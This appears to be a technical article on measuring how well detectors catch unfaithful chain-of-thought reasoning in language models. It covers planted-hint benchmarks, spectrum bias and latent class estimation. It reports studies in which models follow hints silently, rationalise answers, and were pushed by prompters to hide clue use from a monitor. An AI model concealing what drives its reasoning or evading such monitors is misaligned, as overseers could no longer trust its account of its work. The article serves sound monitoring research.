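Even if the first-round kappa were high, both annotators could be making the same mistakes. Levy and colleagues found shared mistakes among their readers. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, far more agreement than guessing would produce, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 questions, but a reference standard with anything like that accuracy would be of little use.

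The same limitation affects other statistics that people use to vouch for a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to science questions by including or leaving out items from ten-item checklists, and so knew the correct verdict on every item. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judged which items each answer contained. Zhu calculated KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it:

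KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − (sum of p(1 − p) over the items) / (variance of the total scores)].

K is the number of items, and p is the share of answers that get a "yes" on a given item. In Zhu's data, each of the 10 items was present in about 55% of the answers, so the sum of p(1 − p) was about 2.47. The variance of the correct totals was about 4.67, which gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are right. On the 180 answers for which the judge's output was usable, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. In almost all of its errors, the judge accepted an item that wasn't there.

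Zhu points out that the near-identical values are partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were concentrated in particular questions and answers, which raised it again. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed from one another. Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge itself requires correct labels or deliberately changing how the judging is done, such as by rewording the judge's instructions.

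Kappa, like KR-20, is calculated from verdicts alone, and repeated errors can raise it in the same way. Zhu's numbers are not direct evidence about kappa, though, because KR-20 does not measure agreement between annotators.

### The case for human labels

Human readers can label chains of thought that nobody has tampered with, but experiments with planted hints can't provide labels for these chains. People who rely on a model's reasoning mostly see untampered chains, and some kinds of unfaithfulness may never appear in a hint experiment. A detector tested only on planted hints could miss all of those kinds.

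Shen, Wang and colleagues present the signs only as "practical substitutes" for the models' unobservable reasoning, and say future work should check whether the signs match what happens inside them. They also recorded which steps led to each unfaithful label, so other people can dispute individual cases, as with the coma question.

The weak point is the claim that unfaithfulness often leaves observable traces. The works cited for it are a paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that human judgement measures plausibility, and an article called "Faith and faithfulness" in the journal *Faith and Philosophy*. The claim may still be true of many chains. But a collection labelled by visible signs can't show how many unfaithful chains have no such signs, and people most need a detector for those chains.

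Labels from human readers are a reasonable test of whether a detector finds visibly suspect reasoning, but using them to measure its sensitivity to unfaithfulness in general requires an assumption that nobody has tested.

### Detectors trained on the same labels

Newer detectors are both trained and scored on these labels. Shen, Tan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FaithCoT-Bench, published a circuit-based detector in May 2026. It compares a graph of the model's internal computation with a graph of its written reasoning. They trained it to find a small difference when a chain was labelled faithful and a large one when it was labelled unfaithful. They chose its threshold on a validation set and tested it on Llama's chains from FaithCoT-Bench. Like a probe trained and scored on hint labels, this detector can get credit for repeating errors in its labels, such as labelling a smooth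 rationalisation as faithful.

One result gives the labels some independent support. Although the training used only the yes-or-no labels, post-hoc chains differed from the internal graph mainly in the content of individual steps, and spurious chains differed mainly in how the steps were connected. But a skipped step also changes how the written sentences connect, so the pattern could come from the text rather than from a mismatch with the model's computation.

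Shen, Tan and colleagues report the best results on all four domains, but their comparison leaves out Faithful-Judge. On the logic questions, their detector has an F1 score of 0.61, while the benchmark paper reports 0.78 for Faithful-Judge on chains from the same model. The two papers may have used different test chains. Even if the chains were identical, Faithful-Judge could score higher either because it detects unfaithful reasoning better or because it relies on the same signs as the annotators, and we can't tell which from these labels.

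## Why accuracy on planted cases may not hold on natural ones

Even if every planted-hint label were correct, a detector that caught 90% of concealed hints might catch a much smaller share of the unfaithful chains in natural cases. Epidemiologists call this problem spectrum bias, which occurs when a study measures a test's accuracy on a different mix of cases from the one people will use it on.

### Clear cases and clear non-cases

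In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can look better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease if the study doesn't include a wide enough variety of patients both with and without the disease. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a blood test for bacterial infection. Doctors were optimistic about both tests at first but later became disillusioned.

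Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a medical test's accuracy can vary between groups of people. Many diseases are a matter of degree. A person has diabetes, for example, if their blood sugar is above a threshold, and a test that measures blood sugar with some error will mostly misclassify people close to that threshold. The test's accuracy therefore depends on how many such people the study includes. Similarly, a pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either obviously pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, where some women are only days into a pregnancy.

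This qualifies the usual claim that sensitivity and specificity don't vary with prevalence. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, the claim holds only under conditions that are rarely met, such as the disease having no borderline cases. Some epidemiologists prefer the term "spectrum effect" because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, a figure from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group. Likewise, a detector's accuracy on planted hints is still valid for planted hints.

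The risk is greatest when researchers recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, write that such studies may compare the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". The first group inflates sensitivity and the second inflates specificity.

One of their examples is a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who are short of breath. Among the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. These patients tended to have high test results, and including them in the study lowered the test's specificity from about 82% to 76%.

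Leaving out unclear test results has a similar effect. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study, which enrolled 183 patients in the order they arrived and required the examiner to give a verdict even when the image was ambiguous, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the first two studies left out the ambiguous scans, but they can't confirm it.

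#### How much separate recruitment inflates accuracy

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) looked for this effect across 218 evaluations of medical tests in 184 studies. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [Se / (1 − Se)] × [Sp / (1 − Sp)].

Studies that recruited a diseased group and a separate control group reported odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has an odds ratio of (0.80/0.20) × (0.90/0.10) = 36. Tripling that gives 108, the odds ratio of a detector with a sensitivity of about 0.87 and a specificity of about 0.94. The odds ratio alone doesn't show how much of the inflation is in sensitivity and how much is in specificity.

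A larger 2006 review of 487 studies put the inflation at 4.9 times for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But only five of the studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the result is compatible with no inflation. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that separate recruitment affects accuracy. The biases it examined generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

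The practical consequences can be large. In an invented example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, based on hospital patients with infections and controls from an orthopaedic clinic. If 10% of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. In a study of the general population, the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%, which lowers that chance to 50%.

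### What selection by answer switching leaves out

Hint collections resemble medical studies that compare severe cases with healthy controls. The unfaithful chains come from prompts in which one explicit cue was strong enough to change the model's answer. The faithful chains often come from prompts with no cue, or from questions the model could already answer. Natural cases may involve several weak influences, or a bias from training that is not in the prompt.

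The usual rule of scoring a chain only if the hint flipped the answer also favours certain questions. Guo and colleagues found that a hint multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by about the same factor, whatever that answer's original probability. The chance that a question enters the collection is (1 − p₀) × p₁, where p₀ is the probability of the hinted answer without the hint and p₁ is its probability with the hint. If the factor is four, p₁ = 4p₀ / (1 + 3p₀).

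| Hinted answer without hint | Hinted answer with hint | Chance of entering the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 97% | 10% |

The hint is equally strong in every row. But if researchers started with the same number of questions in each row, 73% of the cases they collected would come from the two rows where the hinted answer began at 20% or 50%. Most of the cases would therefore be questions on which the model was undecided. A probe that had only learned to recognise indecision might do well on them but fail on natural cases where a model is confident and still misdescribes its reasons.

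Some of the collected cases don't show a clue's influence, because a model's answer can change between attempts without one. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, with no clue either time. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If METR had added a clue to the correct answer before the second attempt, those 16 would have looked like cases of influence.

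#### Correct hints and incorrect hints

Whether the hint is correct also changes the mix of acknowledged and unacknowledged hint use. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), a replication done largely by an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 30 models with six kinds of hint. All of them still followed hints, although Anthropic documents had described such tests as no longer workable on its recent models. The models followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones, but when they did follow an incorrect hint, they acknowledged it more often, by a median of 34 percentage points.

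Part of this gap comes from selection. A correct hint can only switch an answer that was wrong, and models often correct wrong answers on a second try without a hint. The researchers asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the roughly 41% that the model got right at least once. The gap narrowed to 19 points but remained for all 30 models. So a collection built from correct hints would contain a larger share of silent cases than one built from incorrect hints, even with the same model and wording.

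These rates depend on the judge. Claude 3 Opus found considerably fewer acknowledgments than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts, and without trusted labels, nobody could tell which was right. For many of the newest models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning.

#### Planted cases may be the harder ones

Planted cases may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, depending on the detector. In medicine, severe cases are usually easier to detect, and the same may be true of planted cases for a probe that reads activations, because a strong cue could leave a strong internal signal. For an LLM judge, planted cases could be harder. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" and leave no trace of it in the text, whereas a natural rationalisation might include a skipped step or a contradiction. In their summary of *Reasoning models don't always say what they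 think*, Chen and colleagues similarly limit their pessimism about monitoring to settings like theirs, in which the task doesn't require written reasoning.

A biased study can still be informative if the direction of its bias is known. Kohn and colleagues point out that a test with low specificity even among healthy volunteers will certainly have trouble with real patients. By the same argument, researchers could reject any detector that failed on planted hints if planted hints were easier than natural ones, but nobody has established this for LLM judges.

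### Accuracy on correct and incorrect answers

Scoring a detector separately on different kinds of reasoning chain can show how much its accuracy depends on the mix of chains. Angdembay and colleagues did this with the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, splitting the chains by whether the model's answer was correct.

They found that a wrong answer was a fairly good predictor of an "unfaithful" label. In the release they used, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) ended in a wrong answer, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so flagging every wrong answer gives (0.69 + 0.71) / 2, or about 0.70. On the subset where they could calculate every metric, the exact figure was 0.696. This signal is a useful benchmark for other detectors, though it isn't a usable detector because it requires knowing the correct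 answer.

Besides the step-deletion score, they tested several other automatic metrics. Prefix instability measures how much the answer probabilities jump as the model is given the reasoning steps one at a time. A third metric uses a small language model to count the steps that don't follow from the question and the earlier steps. They also mapped which steps relied on which others. They gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the options and the whole response, but not the correct answer, and asked it to score unfaithfulness from 0 to 100.

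| Signal | All chains | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Wrong answer | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step deletion, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Step deletion, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |

The judge's figures come from all 1,303 chains with a detailed label, and the other signals' figures come from 633 chains by Llama and Qwen. The judge was the only signal that clearly beat the wrong-answer benchmark. On chains with incorrect answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, and the map of the steps helped little on either group. The confidence intervals were wide enough that modest effects are still possible, up to an AUROC of about 0.60 for reversed step deletion.

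The unsupported-step count is weaker than it looks, because it rises with the length of the chain. When Angdembay and colleagues used the share of unsupported steps instead, it performed at chance in both groups.

#### Why step deletion points the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues think the step-deletion score measures how much the answer depends on the text, which isn't the same as faithfulness. A model that can solve a problem will often recover the answer after losing a step, so its chain gets a low score, as if it were irrelevant to the answer. A model that has written an argument for an answer it couldn't otherwise reach may depend on every sentence. Among chains with correct answers, those that annotators considered faithful averaged 0.23 and those they considered rationalisations averaged 0.41, although faithful chains are supposed to score higher.

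This explanation fits the finding that the reversal appears among correct answers but nearly disappears among incorrect ones. The reversal also appeared in their hint experiment, where the labels didn't come from annotators. But the faithful chains in that experiment came from problems the model could solve unaided, where their explanation predicts low scores. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore supports the mechanism more than it independently confirms that the metric mismeasures faithfulness.

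#### How much of the judge's gap is real

The judge's AUROC falls from 0.830 on chains with correct answers to 0.679 on chains with incorrect ones, partly because the two groups cover different subjects. Difficult biomedical questions, on which the judge did poorly overall, made up 29% of the chains with incorrect answers but only 1.5% of those with correct ones. Within single subjects, the average gap shrinks from about 0.15 to 0.11. It almost disappears in algebra, where the AUROCs are 0.905 and 0.880, but remains large on logic questions, where they are 0.799 and 0.624.

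The overall AUROC can also reward a judge for detecting wrong answers rather than unfaithful reasoning. In this collection, about 58% of all pairs of a faithful and an unfaithful chain compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, and a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones gets credit in most of these pairs. The judge's scores did predict incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.684. The separate figures avoid this problem because each group contains only correct or only incorrect answers.

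The labels may explain some of the pattern. Annotators probably knew whether each answer was correct, and 69% of the unfaithful chains have wrong answers, compared with 52% in an earlier version of the labels. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the 69% figure may reflect how people annotated this one benchmark rather than how unfaithfulness occurs in general. They trust the difference in detector accuracy more because it also appeared with the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label, but that label came from the same project, so this is limited reassurance. They also used only one judge and one prompt.

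### From constructed examples to human labels

Angdembay and colleagues then tested whether probes trained on their constructed unfaithful chains also work on the human-labelled chains. They trained the probes on instructed justifications and on chains where an unmentioned hint had changed a wrong answer to the correct one. They removed the instruction or hint from the text before recording the activations.

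| Training examples | Model | AUROC on similar examples | On human labels, incorrect answers | On human labels, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed justification | Llama | 0.739 | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Instructed justification | Qwen | 0.809 | – | 0.517 |
| Hint | Llama | 0.752 | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Hint | Qwen | 0.835 | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 result was reliably above chance (p = 0.034 after correcting for two planned tests). The figures on human labels are averaged over all the model's layers, while each figure on similar examples comes from one chosen layer, so the comparison makes the human-label figures look worse. The best single layer for the 0.616 result reached 0.694.

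Angdembay and colleagues found that instructed justifications were easy to detect in all seven models they tried, but probes trained on them were useless on the human labels. They conclude that detectors built from such justifications may measure the wrong thing. A model told to justify an answer may well be in a different internal state from one that rationalises without being asked.

The hint result is more encouraging, but it depends on the type of question. When the hint examples used logic questions instead of mathematics, the two models' results reversed. Llama's probes no longer worked on the human labels, while Qwen's did slightly better than chance, averaging 0.553. The paper treats this second result as exploratory and doesn't correct it for multiple tests.

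The probe's success on Llama is also puzzling, because all the hint chains ended in correct answers, while the human-labelled chains it worked on ended in incorrect ones. One possible explanation is that in both groups the written reasoning didn't lead to the answer the model would have reached alone. This is true of a hint chain only if the hint changed the answer, and it is a guess for the human-labelled chains. Question difficulty is a less likely explanation, because a probe given only the question scored 0.646 on the hint examples but 0.413 on the human labels.

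Llama could often solve the supposedly hint-dependent problems without the hint, so chance switching could have undermined the whole comparison. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the problems that the model failed on two fresh tries, which left 47 of 185 for Llama and 20 of 70 for Qwen. The probes separated these examples from genuine reasoning better than before, as expected with cleaner labels. Llama's average on the human labels was almost unchanged at 0.596, but with so few examples it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078).

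Poor transfer doesn't prove that the probes fail to detect unfaithfulness. The human labels contain errors and are based on visible signs, so there is no reason to expect a probe for concealed influences to match them. Still, a high AUROC on constructed examples doesn't guarantee a high one on other examples.

A detector's accuracy may differ between groups of chains even when none of the examples are constructed. Probes trained on human-labelled chains with incorrect answers didn't work on those with correct answers, and vice versa. On Llama's chains with incorrect answers, the judge's and probe's scores were almost unrelated, and averaging them raised the AUROC from 0.599 for the judge alone to 0.699. This result comes from only 144 chains, but it suggests that different detectors may catch different kinds of unfaithful reasoning.

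### Clues that a model has to work out

A professor's hint can be used without working anything out, but many natural influences might take some reasoning to use. METR tested whether this matters by varying how hard the clues were to use. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a calculation, such as the length of a line of text plus 4,002, or in a brainteaser quoted in an email.

The researchers first measured how often a model could work out each clue when it had to answer immediately. They classed a clue as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring written reasoning if it was right at most 1%. They then combined 131 clues with difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so guessing was very unlikely to succeed, and kept only the problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. If a model then gave the correct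 answer, it had almost certainly used the clue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B.

Among 21,272 chains with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. Even those three labels may be wrong, because the model might have actually solved the problem, as its text suggested.

This number depends on a lenient definition. METR counted a chain as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. That chain counts as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the calculation came from. Under a stricter definition that required the chain to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably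 faithful even with complex clues.

METR's researchers reviewed the chains that an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, had flagged, so the count of three would also leave out any unfaithful chain that o3 missed. The finding is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that when a model can't use a clue without writing out the steps, the steps nearly always appear in the text.

#### A detector with 99% sensitivity

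METR also built a detector for clue use, which is a different target condition from unfaithfulness. METR gave o3 the problem and the chain, but not the original prompt, and asked it to decide whether the model had used a clue. On new prompts, the detector's sensitivity was 99.3% and its specificity 96.2%. Its sensitivity was about 99% even for trivial clues, where the chains were often unfaithful. A chain can evidently misdescribe where the answer came from and still contain enough evidence to detect clue use.

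METR's evaluation compared clear cases with clear non-cases. The reasoning chains that used a clue came from problems the model couldn't solve. The others came from problems it had solved at least once in ten tries, with no clue in the prompt. A judge might partly distinguish the two groups by noticing a failed attempt followed by a sudden answer. METR acknowledges that the two groups of prompts came from different distributions, whereas a real monitor would see only one.

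The unfaithful cases were also unusual. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use them. It then kept only clues that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to get the models to hide their use of clues. The resulting chains of thought included one in "caveman" speech and others in which the model wrote "Eureka!" before answering. The detector still caught them, but METR thinks such oddities probably made detection artificially easy.

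If separate recruitment inflated these figures by the same factor of three that Lijmer and colleagues found in medicine, the detector's true sensitivity and specificity might be about 0.99 and 0.94. Both are still high, but if 2% of chains used a clue, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 35% to 24%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether the medical factor applies here.

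METR expects complex misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage, to show up in chains of thought, because a model would need to write out the plan. It doesn't expect the same of simple influences, such as a job applicant's race affecting how a model rates a CV. The three-in-21,272 result is therefore no reassurance about detecting simple influences.

### Reweighting the subgroups

If a detector's accuracy differs between subgroups, and the planted set contains them in the wrong proportions, researchers can correct for the mix. Overall sensitivity is the average of the subgroup sensitivities, weighted by each subgroup's share of the truly unfaithful cases:

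overall sensitivity = w₁ × Se₁ + w₂ × Se₂ + …

Here Se₁ is the sensitivity in the first subgroup, w₁ is the share of natural unfaithful cases in that subgroup, and the shares add up to 1. Specificity is calculated the same way, but each weight is the subgroup's share of the *faithful* cases.

As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 85% of unfaithful chains with correct answers and 45% of those with incorrect answers. These are invented figures, since Angdembay and colleagues report AUROCs and not sensitivities. In a planted set where every hint pointed to the correct answer, the measured sensitivity would be 0.85. If 69% of natural unfaithful chains have incorrect answers, the overall sensitivity is

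0.31 × 0.85 + 0.69 × 0.45 = 0.57.

With the 52% share from the earlier version of the labels, it would be 0.64.

The weights should reflect how often unfaithful natural chains have wrong answers, but it is easier to count wrong answers among all chains, because that requires only an answer key. In the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 39% of all chains had wrong answers. Using that share would give a sensitivity of 0.69 instead of 0.57, because unfaithful chains were more likely to have wrong answers. Finding the correct weights requires some knowledge of which natural chains are unfaithful, which is what the detector was supposed to find out. Researchers can estimate the weights from a sample of carefully checked natural cases, or at least calculate the sensitivity for a range of plausible shares.

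A subgroup also needs enough planted cases to give a usable estimate. If the 45% came from only ten chains, its 95% margin of error would be roughly 30 percentage points in either direction. Because that subgroup has a weight of 0.69, it alone would add about 21 points of uncertainty to the overall figure.

Reweighting also assumes that the detector is equally sensitive to planted and natural cases within each subgroup. Splitting by correctness isn't enough if, among cases with incorrect answers, the natural ones involve subtler influences or different subjects than the planted ones. Researchers can split the cases further by subject, hint strength or the need for written reasoning, but each split leaves fewer cases per subgroup, and they can only use features they thought to record.

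Reweighting can't correct for kinds of case that are missing from the planted set. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that produce chains of thought supporting "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X, with no hint in either prompt. A planted set made entirely of professor's hints contains no such chains, so it can't be used to estimate the detector's sensitivity on them, which the formula requires.

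Without further evidence, a detector's sensitivity to a kind of unfaithful reasoning missing from the planted cases could be anything from 0 to 1. If the missing kinds make up a share m of natural unfaithful cases, and the detector has sensitivity Se on the rest, its overall sensitivity lies between (1 − m) × Se and (1 − m) × Se + m. If a detector catches 85% of cases of the kinds it was tested on, its overall sensitivity is between about 77% and 87% when m is 10%, and between 51% and 91% when m is 40%. Testing it on another 10,000 cases with a professor's hint would make the 85% estimate more precise but would not change the width of these ranges.

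## Estimating accuracy when no label is trusted

Correcting for an imperfect reference requires knowing its error rates, and reweighting requires trusted labels for some natural cases. Researchers who have neither can still run several detectors on the same chains of thought and count how often the detectors agree. Under strong assumptions, they can work out each detector's accuracy from those counts.

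Suppose one detector flags 38% of chains, another flags 31%, and 22.7% of chains are flagged by both. If their verdicts were unrelated, the overlap would be only 0.38 × 0.31 = 11.8%. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, the extra 10.9 percentage points can only arise because the true label affects both verdicts. Its size depends on how accurate the detectors are and how common unfaithful chains are.

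### The latent class model

A latent class model treats the true label as unobserved, or latent, and predicts how often each pattern of verdicts should occur. With two detectors, the share of chains that both flag is

π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂),

where π is the prevalence. The first part covers unfaithful chains that both detectors catch, and the second covers faithful chains on which both raise a false alarm.

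Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, write out the formula for any number of tests. Let y_j be 1 if test j flags a chain and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a pattern y is

P(y) = π × ∏ [Se_j^(y_j) × (1 − Se_j)^(1 − y_j)] + (1 − π) × ∏ [(1 − Sp_j)^(y_j) × Sp_j^(1 − y_j)],

where ∏ means multiplying over all the tests. If N(y) chains show pattern y, the likelihood of the whole dataset is proportional to the product of P(y)^N(y) over all patterns. Researchers then look for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that make the likelihood as large as possible.

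The model makes three main assumptions:

- Every chain belongs to one of two classes, and all the tests aim at that same distinction.
- The tests are conditionally independent.
- If there are several groups of chains, each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in all of them.

The detectors must all target the same condition. Young's keyword search checked for omissions, while his Sonnet judge seemed to check for missing attributions, so a model that combined them would have no single condition to estimate. The calculation also only finds the split into two classes that best explains the detectors' agreement, and researchers decide what to call each class. If three detectors all tend to flag wrong answers, the class that researchers call "unfaithful" may be closer to "incorrect".

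### Counting unknowns

Each test has two unknown error rates and each group has an unknown prevalence, so R tests in S groups give 2R + S unknowns. Each group has 2^R possible patterns of test results, and their shares must add up to 1, so the data provide 2^R − 1 free proportions per group.

| Design | Unknowns | Free proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one group | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two groups | 6 | 6 |
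| Three tests, one group | 7 | 7 |

With two detectors and one group of chains, very different estimates fit the data equally well. Each row below predicts that the first detector flags 38% of chains, the second flags 31%, and both flag the same 22.7%.

| Prevalence | Detector 1, sensitivity / specificity | Detector 2, sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
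| 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.98 | 0.61 / 0.99 |

Researchers get the top row if they treat detector 2 as a perfect reference. No number of additional chains from the same group would help them choose between the rows, so the accuracies aren't identifiable from these data.

### Two tests in two groups

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that a second group with a different prevalence can settle the matter. Suppose the same two detectors give these results:

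| | Detector 1 flags | Detector 2 flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.227 |
| Group B | 0.17 | 0.115 | 0.0605 |

The solution starts with the differences between the groups. A detector's flag rate is (1 − Sp) + π × J, where J is Youden's J. If its accuracy is the same in both groups, the flag rates differ only because the prevalences do:

D₁ = (π_A − π_B) × J₁ = 0.38 − 0.17 = 0.21,

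D₂ = (π_A − π_B) × J₂ = 0.31 − 0.115 = 0.195.

Next comes the excess agreement within each group, known as the covariance. Under conditional independence it equals π × (1 − π) × J₁ × J₂:

C_A = 0.227 − 0.38 × 0.31 = 0.1092,

C_B = 0.0605 − 0.17 × 0.115 = 0.04095.

Dividing the covariances by D₁ × D₂ cancels J₁ and J₂, which leaves only the prevalences. Define

k = (C_A − C_B) / (D₁ × D₂) = 1.667,

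m = (C_A + C_B) / (D₁ × D₂) = 3.667.

Some algebra then gives

(π_A − π_B)² = 1 / (1 + k² + 2m) = 0.09,

π_A + π_B = 1 − k × (π_A − π_B).

If group A has the higher prevalence, the two prevalences differ by 0.30 and sum to 0.50, so they are 0.40 in group A and 0.10 in the other group. Detector 1 has a J of 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. Its false-alarm rate is 0.38 − 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.10, so its specificity is 0.90 and its sensitivity is 0.80. The same steps give detector 2 a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95.

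#### The mirror image

The negative square root of 0.09, −0.30, gives a second solution, with prevalences of 0.60 and 0.90, detector 1 at 0.10/0.20, and detector 2 at 0.05/0.30. This solution swaps the names of the two classes and predicts exactly the same data.

Hui and Walter rule it out by requiring the established test to have a positive J. Trusting one detector is enough, because a positive covariance shows that both detectors' Js have the same sign, though the data can't show which sign. Assuming a positive J would be safe for most medical tests, but less so for unfaithfulness detectors. Compared with human labels, the step-deletion score ranked chains in the wrong order more often than not.

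Lim and colleagues rule out the mirror image in their web application by requiring every specificity to be above 0.4. That works in this example, but it could fail if both detectors had sensitivities below 0.6, because their mirror-image specificities would then also exceed 0.4. Requiring sensitivity plus specificity to exceed 1 avoids this problem.

#### A favourable case

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results for 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, where the estimated prevalence was 2.7%, and 1,322 people from a sanatorium in Missouri, where it was 71.7%. The estimated sensitivity and specificity were 0.966 and 0.993 for the Mantoux test, and 0.969 and 0.984 for the Tine test.

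Hui and Walter were able to check the model's false-negative rates, because the study that supplied the sanatorium data also reported both tests' results for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. The check doesn't cover false positives, though, and two skin tests don't obviously have the "unrelated bases" that Hui and Walter want for independence.

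The tests were also very accurate and the prevalences very far apart. Estimates become unstable when the prevalences are closer. In the invented example, suppose each group has 1,000 chains, and both detectors flag 240 chains in group A instead of 227, with the other figures unchanged. Detector 1's estimated sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If group B's true prevalence were 0.35 instead of 0.10, the same 13 extra chains would raise the estimate to 1.10, which is impossible for a sensitivity. If the prevalences were equal, D₁ and D₂ would both be zero, and the second group would add no information.

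#### Comparing detectors needs less

Researchers can tell which of two detectors has the higher J without assuming conditional independence, so the comparison works even if the detectors share mistakes. D₁ and D₂ are both proportional to the same difference in prevalence, so their ratio equals J₁/J₂, here 0.21/0.195, or about 1.08. The comparison still requires that each detector be equally accurate across groups and that prevalence really differ between them, and it doesn't show whether either detector is any good.

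### Why enough data may still not be enough

A model can still be unidentifiable when there are at least as many free proportions as unknowns. In *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) call the contrary belief common and point out that the statistician Leo Goodman refuted it in 1974.

*On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from Jones and colleagues in which two tests with correlated errors are applied in three groups. The model has nine unknowns (four error rates, three prevalences and two correlations) and the data provide nine free proportions, yet the model isn't identifiable.

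The proportions are partly redundant because, in the model, every group is a mixture of the same two kinds of case and only the mixing share differs. Once researchers know the results for two groups, they can predict everything about the third group's results except that share. The third group therefore adds one new piece of information instead of three, which makes seven pieces for nine unknowns.

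Goodman's example shows a problem for anyone who wants to divide chains more finely, say into faithful chains, omissions and rationalisations. With four yes-or-no tests and three classes, at least one combination of the 14 unknowns remains undetermined, even though there are 15 free proportions. Fienberg, Hersh and colleagues explain in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data* that this is because the predicted proportions can vary in only 13 independent ways.

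The proper check is whether some combination of small changes to the unknowns would leave every predicted proportion the same. If so, the data can't determine the unknowns. Mathematicians test for this by calculating the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the proportions with respect to the unknowns. Passing establishes only local identifiability, meaning that no *nearby* set of values fits equally well. The Hui–Walter model passes when the prevalences differ and the tests are informative, but the mirror-image solution further away still fits equally well.

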